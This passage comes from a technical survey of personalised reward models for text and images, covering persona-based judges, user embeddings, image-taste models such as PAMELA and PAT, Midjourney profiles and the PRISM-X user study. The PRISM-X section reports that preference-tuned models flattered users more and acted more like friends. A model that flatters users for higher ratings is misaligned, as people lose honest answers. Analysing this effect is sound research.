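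The benchmark keeps only pairs on which several LLM judges disagreed, so low scores are normal. SynthesizeMe raised the accuracy of a judge based on Llama 3.3 70B from 56.7% to 62.0% on conversations from Arena's site, and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. A pooled reward model, trained on tens of thousands of picks from the same two sources, reached 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas to its input changed each figure by less than a point.

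The persona is easy to read and edit, but it may not be what makes the judge more accurate. On the Arena conversations, the judge scored 62.0% with the examples alone and 53.7% with the persona alone, no better than with neither. Personas can also be wrong or too general. GPT-4o-mini compared PRISM users' personas with what those users had said they wanted from a chatbot. It found a strong match for 56% of the personas from the 70B model, but also for 46–47% of randomly paired personas and users.

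*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes a new user profile for every request, because the same person may want brevity in one situation and expressive prose in another. Its reward model uses the user's past picks and any stated wishes to describe what they probably want this time, then turns that description into a weighted rubric and scores each output against it. For the lighthouse story, one reader's rubric might put most of the weight on restraint, while another's might favour a warm ending.

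The model first learned to imitate analyses from OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for analyses that covered the user's known wishes. A final stage focused on difficult pairs. On the same benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter version reached 72.7% on the Arena conversations and 65.3% on PRISM, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a pooled reward model of the same size.

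Part of this lead may come from better reasoning, because the pooled model outputs only a score. But the user's history probably helps too. With no information about the user, o3 scored 64.5% and 56.3%. It scored 69.1% and 63.9% when it was given the user's history and asked to work out a persona and criteria first.

Asking users what they want may work as well as inferring it. On a sample of PRISM pairs, o3 predicted the user's choice 62.4% of the time without information about the user, 64.0% with an inferred persona and 64.2% with the user's own instructions on style. Combining the persona, the instructions and the user's ratings of what mattered to them gave 66.2%. A developer can therefore ask users for a sentence or two about what they want before collecting any choices.

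Some systems use a person's own writing instead. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained a reward model that takes one to three samples of someone's writing and predicts which of two new texts is closer in style. It was right 92–95% of the time, even for genres it hadn't been trained on, while standard reward models scored 63–69%. However, the correct answer in this test was the text that matched the author's style, not the one a reader liked better. Such a reward would suit an assistant that drafts a user's emails or continues their novel, but it may be a poor guide to what they enjoy reading, because someone who writes plain reports may love ornate fantasy.

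### Users with no history

In the worked example, both weights started at zero, which wastes information if most readers like surprise. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the starting weights from earlier users. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, adjusts the weights once using a tenth of a training user's picks and tests the result on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the shared features so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. On PRISM, this predicted 64.9% of new users' picks, compared with 63.1% for fitting each user's weights without a learned start.

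The developer can also choose which pairs to show. Suppose there are two equally common types of reader, one with a weight of 1 on spareness and 0 on surprise, and the other with the reverse. If one draft is both sparer and more surprising, both types pick it 73% of the time, so the developer learns nothing about the reader's type from the answer. If one draft is spare and predictable and the other is ornate and surprising, the two types favour different drafts. A pick for the spare draft then raises the probability that the reader is the first type from 50% to 73%, and three such picks raise it to 95%.

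*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) applies this idea to interface designs. Its method represents a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users and repeatedly picks the pair of designs that should reveal most about the weights. It then predicts the new user's preferences from the choices of the earlier users with the largest weights.

The histories of similar users can supplement a person's own picks but not replace them. P-GenRM can score an output several times for the user and add scores based on similar users' histories. With 16 scores for the user and 8 from similar users, its accuracy on PRISM rose from 65.3% to 68.1%. With 16 from similar users, accuracy fell to 64.6%. With 8 from similar users and none for the user, it was 57.7%, well below the pooled reward.

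Informative pairs can be unpleasant for the user, who has to read both drafts. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) therefore count the quality of every answer shown, even while the system is still learning. In their test, simulated students each asked a tutor 24 questions and chose between answers in two of six teaching styles. The system started with no data and used each completed session to improve its starting guess for the next student. Compared with showing random pairs, it removed 44–48% of the avoidable loss in quality. This reduction was a little over half of what the same kind of model could achieve if given each student's best settings in advance.

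*PerSPL* (2026) gets more out of the same few picks by using a personal reward model's own predictions as extra training labels. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a request, so the method first subtracts the average score of each pair. Labelling this way saves the user effort, but it can reinforce an early mistake. After the third pick in the worked example, a model that labelled more drafts for itself could become more confident about surprise without any new evidence about the reader.

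### Comparisons on the same data

Researchers usually test their methods on different data, which makes the results hard to compare. Cai and colleagues ran several methods on the same two datasets of real people's choices. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted new users' choices. It includes LoRe, which Barreto and colleagues say has the same design as their own model.

| Method | What it stores for each user | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
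|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Nothing | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | Weights on shared features | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| PAL | Mixture of prototypes | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| VPL | Embedding | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted judge | Persona and examples | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| SynthesizeMe, trained reward model | Persona and examples | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights with a learned start | 64.9% | 69.0% |

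New users supplied picks from about three conversations on PRISM and 50 picks each on the summaries. Most personal methods did no better than the pooled reward, and PAL did worse on both datasets, despite its 91.6% with simulated users. The best method gained about one point. (Cai and colleagues' headline results are slightly higher, but they use a newer base model than most of the competing methods.)

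*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. It compares eight methods on three datasets. The first records which Reddit summaries five people preferred. In the second, GPT-4 played six users with opposing preferences, and in the third, eight existing reward models played the users. The best method on all three was a reward-model version of Li, Zhou and colleagues' user embedding. A separate reward model for each user came second overall, and sharing data across users improved on it by at most 6%.

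That makes separate models a strong baseline, but only for users with very many judgements. When the researchers tested methods on new users, they used separate models trained on 100,000 judgements as the upper limit, which is more judgements than any human reader will supply.

The amount of disagreement mattered more than the choice of method. All methods except one performed about equally well on the summaries, but the gap between methods reached 36% on the data where users disagreed strongly. The pooled reward failed one of the eight simulated users, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A separate model captured this user's preferences, while the shared embedding captured them only in part.

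For new users, Dong and colleagues tried 30, 100 and 300 picks, again using reward models to simulate the users. Group preference optimisation, which trains a small network on many users to predict someone's next pick from their earlier ones, came close to the upper limit. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than pooling. But simulated users make personalisation look easier than it is. On PRISM, where the picks come from real people, Cai and colleagues found that group preference optimisation only equalled the pooled reward, probably because real people's picks are inconsistent and PRISM has few from each person.

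Personalising a reward model can also weaken its other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% on the two simulated datasets, but hardly changed on the summaries, where users disagreed less. The tests measured which answers the reward model preferred, not what a story model trained on it would write, but the drop is another reason to keep shared standards in a separate reward.

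### Choosing a method

Before personalising a reward model, a developer should estimate how much accuracy this could add. People don't always make the same choice twice, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. The possible gain is the difference between that limit and the accuracy of a single model trained on everyone's judgements.

A pooled reward can score poorly even when people mostly agree. For the five people who judged Reddit summaries, the majority's choice matched each person's own pick 81–87% of the time, though this is slightly inflated because each person's vote counts towards the majority. The pooled reward in Cai and colleagues' test predicted only about 68% of picks on the same kind of summaries. Many of its errors therefore probably concern preferences that people share, and a better pooled reward would fix more of them than a personal one.

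The following guide is a judgement based on these studies, nearly all of which used chat or summaries rather than stories.

| Judgements from the user | Users mostly agree | Users disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pooled reward | Pooled reward, plus the user's wishes in a sentence or two |
| 5–30 | Pooled reward | Pooled reward, plus an LLM judge with a written profile and past picks as examples |
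| 30–300 | Pooled reward | Shared features with personal weights and a learned start, or an embedding from an encoder |
| Thousands | Pooled reward, or a shared model with user embeddings | User embeddings, or a separate model for someone with unusual tastes |

With five to thirty picks, a written profile is practical because it needs no data from other users, works with any capable language model, and can be corrected by the user. In SynthesizeMe's tests on the Arena conversations, five picks were enough for the profile-guided judge to beat one with no personal information, and each further pick up to 15 added about 0.8 points. On its own, the profile-guided judge was still less accurate than a pooled reward trained on plenty of similar data, so it should supplement that reward rather than replace it. A developer who has labelled picks from hundreds of users could also try personal weights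 at this stage, since Barreto and colleagues' method needed only ten picks from each simulated user.

Whichever method they choose, developers should set aside some of each user's picks and check that the personal reward predicts them better than the pooled one. This check needs a lot of data. With 2,500 test picks, an accuracy of about 65% has a margin of error of roughly 2 percentage points, as large as many of the gains these studies report. With ten test picks from one person, the margin is about 30 points. Developers can therefore tell whether personalisation helps users on average long before they can tell whether it helps a particular user.

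## Steering an image generator towards one person's taste

Taste in images is easier to learn than taste in stories because people can judge an image in seconds. At five seconds each, rating 200 images takes about 17 minutes, roughly as long as comparing two pairs of 1,000-word drafts. Researchers can therefore study the whole process, from collecting a person's ratings to generating new images with the reward learned from them.

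### From ratings to predictions

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete case, a dataset and reward model called PAMELA. The dataset contains about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana. The images range from portraits and still lifes to product photography. About 200 people rated an average of 365 images each, on a slider from "bad" to "excellent". Fifteen people rated each image, so the data shows where raters disagree as well as what they like on average.

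The model predicts a rating from the image, its prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the user's demographic details and a user embedding. Existing models turn the images and text into numbers, and training adjusts only the user embeddings and a small network that combines the inputs. The team also trained the model on earlier ratings of about 12,000 artworks and 30,000 photographs.

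New users have no embedding, so PAMELA builds one from the embeddings of training users. The new user rates 15 images, and PAMELA averages the numerical representations of those images, giving more weight to higher-rated ones. It then finds the five training users with the most similar averages and uses a weighted mixture of their embeddings. Each weight is proportional to e^(similarity/0.1), so a neighbour whose similarity is 0.05 higher counts about 1.65 times as much. This is a rough way to find people with similar tastes. Even an image the user dislikes contributes to the average, so with only 15 images the result depends partly on which ones the user saw.

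The table shows the results for 27 new users, alongside HPSv3, the best of the six pooled models in the comparison.

| | PAMELA | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users: pairs ranked correctly | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Individual users: correlation with actual ratings | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Average ratings: pairs ranked correctly | 68.0% | 67.7% |

A harder test uses only pairs of images on which users disagreed. PAMELA ranked 61.4% of these correctly for users in its training data and 55.2% for new users, where chance is 50%. Some of this success may reflect popular taste, because a pooled model that predicts the majority's preference can beat chance when users split unevenly. Maerten and colleagues argue that a pooled model can do no better than chance on these pairs, but they did not test one.

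### Why the gains are small

Many of the pairs are nearly tied. The slider is continuous, so a pair counts as a preference even if the user rated the two images almost the same. When the researchers left out pairs that differed by less than one labelled step on the scale, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, so the gap widened only slightly. Near-ties therefore explain why both models score low, but they don't explain why personalisation adds so little.

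A better explanation is that 15 ratings give little information about a new user. With five ratings, PAMELA's accuracy was 63.7–64.1%, slightly below HPSv3's. Accuracy peaked at 66.3% and fell to about 65% with 20 or 25 ratings, although more ratings should help. The researchers report results for all these settings on the test set and use the best one as their main result, so 66.3% is probably slightly too high.

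The borrowed embedding may not help new users. Averaged over PAMELA and the two older datasets, removing user embeddings from the model raised its accuracy for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, but lowered it for users in the training data from 73.1% to 71.2%. An embedding learned from hundreds of ratings therefore seems to capture some of a user's taste, but the model's two-point lead over HPSv3 for new users may come from better training data rather than personalisation.

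Even a modest correlation can be useful when a generator makes many candidates. Suppose a user's liking for 20 versions of an image follows a bell curve. If predictions correlate with liking at 0.47, the version with the highest prediction will on average be 0.88 standard deviations above that user's mean. At HPSv3's correlation of 0.44, it will be 0.83 above. Choosing among 20 versions is therefore well worth doing, but using one model rather than the other makes little difference. These estimates assume that both models predict as well for versions of one image as they did on the test, where most pairs apparently showed different subjects. They also assume that the models stay accurate when a search targets images that score well.

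### From predictions to images

Maerten and colleagues used the predictions to guide image generation by rewriting the prompt. A language model writes 20 variations of the user's prompt, FLUX.2 makes an image from each, and PAMELA scores the images for that user. The best prompt becomes the example for the next round. The search runs for up to five rounds, or 100 images, and stops early if the score fails to improve twice in a row. The language model's instructions allow it to change the lighting, composition, colour, mood and camera settings but not the subject.

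For a prompt asking for raw concrete walls with fig plants, the search selected a weathered wall in a mystical forest for one user, a low-angle view of a city street in vibrant colours for another, and a wide shot in golden afternoon light for a third. Each user got similar results when the researchers repeated the search, which shows that it is stable but not that it found what the person likes. The search can also add content that nobody asked for, such as the forest and the street.

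The researchers recruited six users from the training data to choose between images in a blind comparison. Each of the 18 prompts had nine images: one optimised for each participant, one for each of two pooled models, and one generated from the original prompt. The participants made 7,650 comparisons, and the researchers fitted the Bradley–Terry model to their choices. The last column shows the resulting scores as win rates.

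| Image | Score | Expected win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, optimised for the viewer | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, optimised for another user | 1038 | 53% |
| Original prompt | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The difference between the top two rows is the fairest measure of personalisation, because the same model and search produced both sets of images. A 27-point lead means that people would prefer the image made for them to one made for somebody else about 54% of the time. Images optimised for somebody else still achieved nearly half of the improvement over the original image.

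All six participants had already rated many images, so the study does not show how well PAMELA can steer images for someone who has rated only 15. For their steering experiments, Maerten and colleagues chose users whose ratings were known to differ. If they chose these six in the same way, the benefit for typical users is probably smaller.

HPSv3 predicted people's ratings almost as well as PAMELA did, but optimising prompts for its score produced worse images than leaving the prompts unchanged. This over-optimisation made images oversaturated and gave them an obvious "AI look". PAMELA may have avoided the problem because of its training data rather than its personalisation. It was trained on images from recent generators, including FLUX.2, which also made the images in this study.

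### Guiding generation directly

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) steers the generator without changing the prompt. Its method, PAT, works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into an image. Different noise gives a different image for the same prompt, so PAT looks for noise that leads to an image the user should like.

The method first learns a compact reward for each user. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, labelled 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. A neural network compressed these labels into 50 dimensions. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of an image's scores on these dimensions, as in Barreto and colleagues' method for text. The weights combine a part that all users share with a personal adjustment, which a penalty keeps small.

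The researchers tested this reward on 631 people in Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices between AI images. It predicted about 77% of each person's held-out choices, versus about 70% when everyone had the same weights. Both versions learned from the same data, so this is better evidence for personal weights than PAMELA's lead over HPSv3. However, 390 of the 631 people supplied more than 60 pairs for training. The researchers also do not rule out that pairs from the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, which would make the task easier.

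To make an image, PAT generates one from random noise, calculates how a small change to the noise would affect the reward, and adjusts it:

new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of the reward

The gradient is the direction in which the reward rises fastest. After PAT adjusted the noise for Stable Diffusion 3.5 along the gradient 30 times, the resulting images won 63.0% of comparisons with the generator's ordinary output. Four general measures of quality and prompt-following barely changed, so PAT did not win simply by making better images for everyone. But GPT-5.5 judged the comparisons by inferring each user's taste from ten recorded choices. The win rate therefore measures agreement with a language model's guess about each user's taste, and nobody checked whether the users themselves would agree.

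### Writing out a user's preferences

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) introduces PIGReward, a reward model that describes a user's taste in words. It works much as P-GenRM does for text. It explains the user's past choices, derives personal criteria from those explanations and the two new images, and scores both images on each criterion.

The team also built a benchmark, PIGBench, from 75 records of people ranking four different images for the same simple prompt. PIGReward predicted 84.9% of preferences, compared with 67.9% for the best model without information about the user. These percentages fit a test of only 53 or 106 comparisons, so the margin of error is 7 to 10 points. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward reached 63.8%, while the untrained model it is based on reached 61.5% using the same past choices. Lee and colleagues argue that preferences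 in Pick-a-Pic vary little between users, but this is hard to reconcile with PAT's large gain on the same dataset.

PIGReward can also train a model to rewrite prompts. It compares images from two versions of a prompt, and direct preference optimisation teaches the rewriting model to favour the winning version. The people who had ranked images for PIGBench preferred the resulting images to those made from the original prompts and from prompts rewritten by a general-purpose optimiser.

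Data from similar users can help with image editing too. Dunlop, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization*, train a language model to write personal editing instructions, which an image generator then carries out. Each training example contributes to the loss in two ways:

loss = loss for this user + 0.15 × weighted average loss for three similar users

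The more likes and dislikes two people share, the more each person's preferences count in training the system for the other. If someone often adds a stone fireplace and a worn leather sofa to pictures of rooms, and similar users also add wooden beams, the system can add beams to that person's pictures too. The person may welcome the suggestion or find it an unwanted change.

The training data consists of 3,000 invented users, which limits what the results can show. Fifty people read descriptions of some of these users and guessed which of three edits each would prefer. They chose the collaborative method's edit 61.6% of the time. In a smaller study, ten real people selected their likes and dislikes from 45 concepts, such as neon colours and watercolour, and then saw edits of five objects. Between 45% and 100% preferred the collaborative version, depending on the object. This shows that the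 system can apply preferences people have stated, but not that it can infer tastes they haven't stated.

### Where to apply the reward

A developer can also retrain the generator to take a user's preferences as an extra input. *PIPE*, for example, describes each user as a mixture of basic user types and builds that mixture into the diffusion process.

| | Rewriting the prompt | Guiding generation | Retraining the generator |
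|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Any generator that accepts text | The generator's internals, and a reward with a gradient | The generator's internals, and preference data for training |
| Work for each request | Up to 100 trial images in PAMELA, or one if a trained model writes the prompt | About 30 trial images in PAT, plus the gradients | Close to that of an ordinary image |
| What the user can read and change | The new prompt | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
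| When a better generator appears | Switch to it and check the reward | Connect the reward to it and check the reward | Train again |

Rewriting the prompt is most practical for developers who use another company's generator, but it can only make changes that words can describe and the generator will follow. Guiding generation can adjust details that are hard to describe, but each image takes much longer. Retraining makes sense for a company with its own generator and many users, because the company does most of the work once.

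Of the studies covered here, only the one by Bai and colleagues compares methods directly. Against ordinary output, PAT won 63.0% of comparisons, a retrained generator 58.5%, and a written profile added to the prompt 55.7%. The test favoured PAT, because the other two methods used only four of each user's past choices. It also did not include a prompt search like PAMELA's.

### Taste profiles in Midjourney

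Commercial image generators already learn their users' tastes. Midjourney's *Personalization* describes one version, in which users choose between pairs of images to build a profile, then apply it by adding a short code to a prompt. They can also use another person's code. A setting from 0 to 1,000, with a default of 100, controls how strongly the profile affects the image.

According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs 40 ratings to start and should be fairly stable after 200, although 2,000 will still improve it. Users can keep several profiles for different projects or people, which is useful when a designer's taste differs from a client's. They can also define a style without ratings by collecting images in a moodboard. According to Midjourney's *Moodboards*, codes already generated from a moodboard still work in prompts after the user deletes it.

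Midjourney later replaced the pairs with a scrolling list from which users pick images they like. Its *Personalization and Web Updates* calls the list faster and more accurate but gives no figures. Profiles can also carry over to a new model version. *Using the Website* lists the main profile from version 7 as compatible with version 8.2.

This documentation explains how to create and use a profile, but not whether the profile rewrites the prompt, guides generation or feeds into a retrained model, or whether it draws on other users' ratings. Midjourney also reports no accuracy on held-out choices and no blind comparison between images made with a user's own profile and images made with someone else's. Without that comparison, a user can't know whether 200 ratings lead to a stronger preference than the 54% that PAMELA achieved.

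## Testing whether personalisation serves the person

A reader may prefer a personalised version of the lighthouse story to the system's earlier version, but personalisation may not be the reason. The personalised model has also had more training, which might have improved its stories for everyone. To isolate the effect of personalisation, a developer needs to compare the personalised model with a pooled model trained from the same base model on the same judgements, but without information about who gave them.

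A win over the pooled model may not show that the profile captured the reader's taste, because adding anyone's profile can change what a model writes, for example by making it more specific. The reader should therefore also compare a story made with their own profile to one made with somebody else's, as participants in the PAMELA study did with images.

The verdict should also come from the reader rather than from a language model imitating them, although researchers often use a model because it is much cheaper.

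### People judging models trained on their own preferences

The largest test by real users is *PRISM-X*, from May 2026. The researchers trained models on the ratings that people gave for the PRISM dataset in late 2023, and invited the same people back two years later. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which:

- **Personal:** Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, trained by personalised DPO with an embedding for each participant.
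- **Pooled:** the same model, trained by ordinary DPO on everyone's preferences together.
- **Generic:** the same model as its developer, Meta, released it.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt. Some descriptions gave only details such as age and employment, while others added GPT-4o's summary of the person's earlier conversations and preferences.

Each participant held conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw a response from each model and picked their favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. (The payments were hypothetical.)

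| | Personal | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite first response | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation, relative to generic | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Rating, relative to generic | +5.78 | +4.33 | 0 | −3.61 |
| Weekly payment, relative to generic | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 0 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's preferences clearly helped, even in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover. But the pooled model achieved three quarters of the personal model's improvement in ratings. The personal model scored 1.46 points higher out of 100 and ranked above the pooled model in only 51% of comparisons (95% interval 49–53%).

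Even the 1.46-point lead is in doubt, because technical errors occurred in about 7% of conversations and affected the pooled model most often. A model that failed on its first response lost about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors statistically. Dropping the affected data instead shrinks the lead to between 0.4 and 0.9 points, depending on how much is dropped, and leaves it within the margin of error.

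Outdated preferences probably don't explain the small lead. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% of participants said it still represented their views. A shortage of data is a more likely explanation, because the average PRISM participant had rated only about 46 responses over five or six conversations. The researchers also suggest that a pooled model can adapt to users through their requests. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, the model can learn to give that answer without knowing who is asking. Someone who asks a pooled story model for "a bleak story with no explanation" also tells it a good deal about their taste.

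No participant in the study talked to a model tuned to someone else. Without that comparison, even a clear advantage over the pooled model could come from some general benefit of training with embeddings.

The poor result for prompting is weak evidence about commercial assistants, which use much stronger models and more careful prompts. Here, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored about 6 points lower than the prompted 8-billion-parameter model.

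### What the extra training changed

The tuned models did better partly because their responses were longer. Their first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted ones. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being the favourite by 1.57. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would raise their odds by about 25% over the generic model, but the odds actually rose by 46% for the personal model and 31% for the pooled one. The prompted models' shorter responses would lower their odds by 18%, close to the actual drop of 20%, so prompting may have failed mainly because it made the responses shorter.

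The personal model still beat the generic one in first choices, rankings and ratings when responses were adjusted for length. Length can't explain its lead over the pooled model, because the two models' first responses were about equally long.

The tuned models also flattered people more. GPT-5.4 scored the responses from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the generic and prompted models on sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a 4.9-point increase in participants' ratings, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

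Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution. The tuned models' average rating was about 7 points higher than the other models'. Specificity would account for about 2.2 of those points, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so the true contributions could differ. The figures also combine the personal and pooled models, so they don't show whether personalisation itself leads to more flattery.

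*PRISM-X* provides limited evidence about creative work because its models were small and learned from short replies. PRISM's chatbots had instructions to stay under 50 words. Replies this short leave little room for differences in taste compared with a 1,000-word story, where readers can disagree about the voice, pace and ending. Personalisation could therefore help more with stories than it did here, but the study provides no evidence that it does.

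### Language models as stand-ins for users

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four conversations the real person had held. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and ranked those.

| | Rank correlation with the person's ranking | Identified the person's favourite |
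|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of models are in the same order in two rankings. A correlation of 0.22 means GPT-4o agreed with the person on 61% of pairs, while 0.57 means people's ratings agreed with their own rankings on about 78%. People gave those ratings and rankings in the same session, and would probably have been less consistent if they had given them a week apart.

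Yet the simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated with real users' scores at 0.98 or higher. Errors about individuals largely cancel out over nearly 2,000 rankings. GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever model came first in its prompt. After its own conversations, it ranked that model best 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2%. Because the researchers randomised the order, this bias did not benefit any particular model overall.

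A correlation across only four models is a weak test, especially when some differ widely in quality. The relevant difference for personalisation is the small one between the personal and pooled models, and GPT-4o put those two in the wrong order when it ranked people's real conversations. Simulated PRISM users preferred personalised DPO in 62–66% of comparisons (counting ties as wins) in Li, Zhou and colleagues' original test, while the real people in *PRISM-X* preferred it to the pooled model in only 51%.

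Simulated users also behaved differently from real ones in conversation. They wrote polished, wordy messages, avoided subjects such as abortion, and flattered the models far more. In real conversations, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other in the next turn. In simulated ones, the model became slightly less flattering when the user became more so. A developer who relied on simulated users could therefore miss flattery that escalates with real ones.

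GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since trained language models to simulate users. Newer simulators may do better, but developers should still check them against individual people as well as average results.

Participants' behaviour was also an unreliable guide to which model they preferred. They said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, only 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. Reading time and the number of follow-up requests could be similarly unreliable signals for a story-writing service.

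### High scores without knowing the user

A reward model can also appear to match people's tastes when it has no information about them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user and paired with a rubric of what that user wanted from the answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and another that deliberately avoided it. A reward model passes if it ranks the first answer higher.

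Without any profile or rubric, the best judge scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas, and many others scored 65–70%, although about 50% would be expected. Ma and colleagues explain that what one user wants partly overlaps with what most people want. In one example, the user's rubric called for advice on communicating with a supervisor. A general reward model could easily prefer the answer that gave this advice, because the advice is sensible for almost anyone in that situation.

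The two answers also differed in general quality, although the paper says they differ only in how well they suit the user. Human annotators gave the answers that followed the rubric 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.7. Simple classifiers that used only function words, or measures such as sentence length and punctuation, picked the right answer up to 65% of the time. Some of the 72–76% therefore probably comes from quality and style rather than the users' wishes.

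Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when given the user's rubric. This shows the answer pairs are clear, but it overstates what a real system could achieve, because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the answers from those rubrics. A real system has to infer what a user wants from their history, which proved difficult. Adding the raw history to the prompts of general reward models usually made them less accurate. They did better when another model first turned the history into a predicted rubric, often making them more accurate than they were with no profile.

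A personal reward that scores 75% on such a benchmark may therefore have learned nothing about individuals. The right baseline is the score that the best available model without user information gets on the same pairs, rather than the 50% expected from chance.

A reward model's high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee better output. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model. Their benchmark's ranking of the reward models had a correlation of only 0.26 with the ranking by selection results and 0.37 with the ranking by training results, though they call the benchmark a faithful predictor of these results. The correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but too weak for the benchmark to replace testing the finished answers.

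### Replacing the right profile with a wrong one

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that a profile belongs to the right person. The study took 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese AI assistant, each with a profile of seven traits: feedback habits, age, device type, AI use, stage of life, region and education. Seven language models answered each request with and without the profile. A reward model then judged which answer the user would prefer.

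When the judge knew nothing about the user, it preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons. With the user's profile, it preferred that answer in only 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this 7.7-point shift, or about 4.4 points, and left the other 3.3. Hong and colleagues conclude that matching the profile to the user drives the effect, but in their results only a little over half of it depended on having the right profile. Some of the remainder could also come from the match, since a scrambled profile may still fit the user in some respects.

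Even with the right profile, the judge preferred the unpersonalised answer more often than not. Most models gave shorter answers when given a profile, and those that shortened their answers most did worst. Results also varied widely between users. The judge preferred personalised answers in over 60% of comparisons for users who often give feedback or tend to be critical, but in under 40% for those who give little or no feedback.

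Personalised answers won 50.2% of comparisons at the start of a conversation, but only 41.2% after earlier messages. This supports the idea that a model can already learn from the conversation much of what it would learn from a profile. Of the 12 kinds of task, personalisation did best on creative entertainment, but even there personalised answers won only 50.2% of comparisons. A profile that includes someone's age and phone but not their favourite books may be a poor guide to their taste in stories.

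All these preferences come from the judge, so its accuracy matters. Hong and colleagues checked it on 800 pairs of answers where users' behaviour showed which answer they preferred. The judge matched 76.9% of these choices without the profile and 81.9% with it. The best general-purpose model, prompted to act as a judge, matched 65.3% without the profile. Nearly three quarters of the profile's benefit came from pairs that differed in style, where the judge's accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. An empty profile had almost no effect on accuracy.

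This is a much better check than most simulated users receive. But human annotators who saw only the conversations matched 82.7% of the users' choices, and the judge needed a profile to do almost as well as these annotators did without one. Most of the choices therefore probably reflect shared standards or wishes that were clear from the conversation.

### What people say they want and what they reward

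Asking users about their taste might avoid these problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they wanted with how they rated 29,347 responses. The participants had first rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, creativity, safety and helpfulness.

Response length, which the survey had not covered, had the strongest influence on ratings. Among responses to the same request, an increase in length of one standard deviation went with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers took away 2.1.

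People's stated priorities did little to predict which features of a text they would reward. The researchers chose a measurable feature to represent each quality, such as variety of vocabulary for creativity. Participants who said a quality mattered more to them did not, on average, give its feature noticeably more weight. In a test similar to scrambling profiles, the researchers randomly shuffled the stated priorities among participants, and the correct assignment was not reliably better than the shuffled ones.

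People may still understand their own tastes, since those who valued a quality gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that *other* participants considered strong in it. Vocabulary may be a poor measure of creativity. But developers would find it hard to turn "I value creativity" into a reward, because the statement doesn't specify which features of a story this reader finds creative.

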